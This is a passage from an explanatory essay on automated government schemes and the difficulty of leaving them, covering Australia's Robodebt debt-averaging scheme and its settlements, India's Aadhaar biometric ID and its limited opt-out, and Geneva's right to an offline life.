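The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). During those three years, recipients won many cases before an appeals tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not bring one. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level either, so each win cancelled one person's debt and left the method in use.

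The departments also avoided written advice that might have stopped them. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how the social services lawyers asked in September 2017 for advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. In 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for the final version. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, in a preface reprinted in *Report* (Tasmanian Times, 2023). The national anti-corruption watchdog later found that a former deputy secretary had corruptly misled the ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017, but it did not refer the matter for criminal charges (Canberra Daily).

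Although the scheme had no written penalty for complaining, in early 2017 the office of the human services minister, Alan Tudge, gave journalists personal information about recipients who had criticised it in the media. The commission called this an abuse of power and found that it was meant partly to discourage criticism. Other recipients could reasonably conclude that their own information might be published if they spoke to a reporter.

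Robodebt became harder to abandon as it grew, because each expansion added expected savings to the government's budget, and ending the scheme would have left a gap that ministers had to fill or explain. Even so, a single court case was enough to end it.

Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, sued with the help of a legal aid body after the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on the basis of averaging alone. Eight days later it agreed to a Federal Court order declaring her debt invalid. The case took less than a year, but it came about five years after the first internal doubts and three years after the public outcry. No higher court had ruled on averaging before, partly because the government cancelled the debts of people who sued, as it had with an earlier claimant, Madeleine Masterton.

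### What the refunds covered

The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported, and had demanded roughly A$1 billion more that it had not collected. A class action led to a settlement in 2020 that newspapers valued at A$1.2 billion. Most of that sum returned people's own money or cancelled debts they had never owed:

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
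| Refunds | about 720 |
| Cancelled debts | about 400 |
| Compensation agreed in 2020, including legal costs | 112 |
| Further compensation agreed in 2025 | 475 |

The royal commission reported in July 2023, and its evidence of what officials had known gave the claimants grounds to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, subject to court approval. Divided equally, the A$475 million would come to about A$1,100 for each of the roughly 433,000 people who had received unlawful demands. Before this settlement, the scheme had cost the government about A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and had saved it about A$406 million.

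Refunds could not undo all the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of young people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Someone who sold a car in 2017 to pay a false debt had the payment refunded three years later, but did not get back the car or the job that depended on it.

The court order ended averaging, but the welfare agency still compares its records with the tax office's. It now receives employers' payroll reports for each pay period, so it has less need to estimate people's income. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024 through a different automated process. Parliament had required officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the government had left the process unchanged.

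### India's Aadhaar number

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Indian government links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issued the first in September 2010 and has since issued more than 1.4 billion. Someone collecting subsidised grain typically gives the number and puts a finger on a scanner, and software compares the print with the stored one. If the match fails, the person may not get the grain they are entitled to.

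Enrolment in Aadhaar was voluntary in principle, but one office after another asked for the number. In a randomised experiment covering 15 million people in the state of Jharkhand, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that requiring fingerprint checks for subsidised food did not by itself reduce theft from the programme. It did cut benefits by 10 per cent for people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. Refusing to enrol could therefore mean less food for a poor household, but would have little effect on a richer one that bought its grain in an ordinary shop.

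K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the scheme in the Supreme Court in 2012, when about 200 million people had a number. The Court ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking one, but agencies kept asking for it. By the time the Court ruled on 26 September 2018, more than 1.2 billion people had enrolled. The four judges in the majority upheld the scheme for welfare benefits and tax. They struck down rules that tied the number to bank accounts and mobile phones, and a provision that let private companies demand it. They also cut how long UIDAI may keep records of each identity check from five years to six months.

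One of the majority's reasons comes close to describing lock-in. The judges considered evidence that fingerprint and iris checks sometimes failed, but said that ending Aadhaar would hurt the 99.76 per cent of beneficiaries for whom it worked. By 2018 the welfare offices had built their procedures around the number, so the judges counted those people's reliance on it as a reason to keep it, an argument that would have been much weaker in 2012. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, found the whole act unconstitutional and would have ordered the data destroyed after a year unless Parliament passed a proper law.

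### Leaving at eighteen, and not after

The majority did give one group a right to leave. Parents can enrol a child who is too young to consent, so the judges held that the child must be able to leave on reaching adulthood. Parliament put this into law in 2019. A person enrolled as a child may apply to cancel the number within six months of turning 18, and UIDAI must then cancel it. Someone who turned 18 on 1 May 2026 had until about the end of October to apply. After that, like other adults, they had no right to cancel.

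The window for cancelling Aadhaar is short, and few 18-year-olds are likely to know about it. Indian tax law also discourages cancelling. It requires most taxpayers to link their tax number to Aadhaar, and since July 2023 unlinked numbers have not worked. People with unlinked numbers cannot receive refunds, and employers and banks deduct their tax at a higher rate. A young person who cancels Aadhaar and then finds a job will probably need to enrol again, so the right is useful mainly to people who need neither state benefits nor a taxable income.

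People who enrolled in Aadhaar as adults cannot leave it, but they can limit how their number is used. UIDAI lets them lock their fingerprints and iris scans so that nobody can use these to verify identity. They can also lock the number itself and give out a temporary 16-digit substitute. Banks and phone companies must accept other identification and may not refuse service to someone who declines to use Aadhaar. But the record stays in the database, and people still need the number for tax and most benefits. In December 2018 *The Hindu* reported that the law ministry had suggested letting all citizens cancel their numbers, but the 2019 law gave that right only to those enrolled as children.

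In 2025 UIDAI deactivated more than 20 million numbers belonging to people who had died, so the lack of an opt-out for adults is a policy choice, not a technical limit. The government's best argument for this policy is that fraud would be easier if people could cancel their number and enrol again. That could justify keeping a fingerprint record to detect a second enrolment, but not refusing to cancel a number its holder doesn't want to use.

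People could object to Aadhaar without losing the number, but criticism carried some risk. In January 2018 *The Tribune* reported that its journalist Rachna Khaira had bought access to the database for 500 rupees. UIDAI, the agency responsible for the database, responded with a police complaint that named her. At the time only UIDAI could bring a criminal complaint under the Aadhaar Act, so people whose data had leaked had to rely on it to do so. The 2019 amendment lets them bring complaints themselves.

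The same 2019 law restored the private uses that the Court had struck down, in a milder form, by allowing banks and phone companies to use Aadhaar if the customer agreed. In January 2025 the government widened the range of private organisations that may apply to check identities with it. Customers can refuse in theory, but an Aadhaar check often takes minutes while paper documents may take days, so convenience has partly replaced compulsion as the reason people use Aadhaar.

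In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional amendment that creates a right to "digital integrity", including a right to a life offline. A resident could rely on it if, say, a cantonal office accepted permit applications only through an app. The office would then have to offer a counter or a paper form at the canton's expense. The amendment binds the canton's authorities more clearly than it binds private companies, so it would probably not help someone whose landlord or bank deals with customers only online. Residents also have to make the claim themselves, and judges have yet to settle how much inconvenience an office may impose on people who choose paper.
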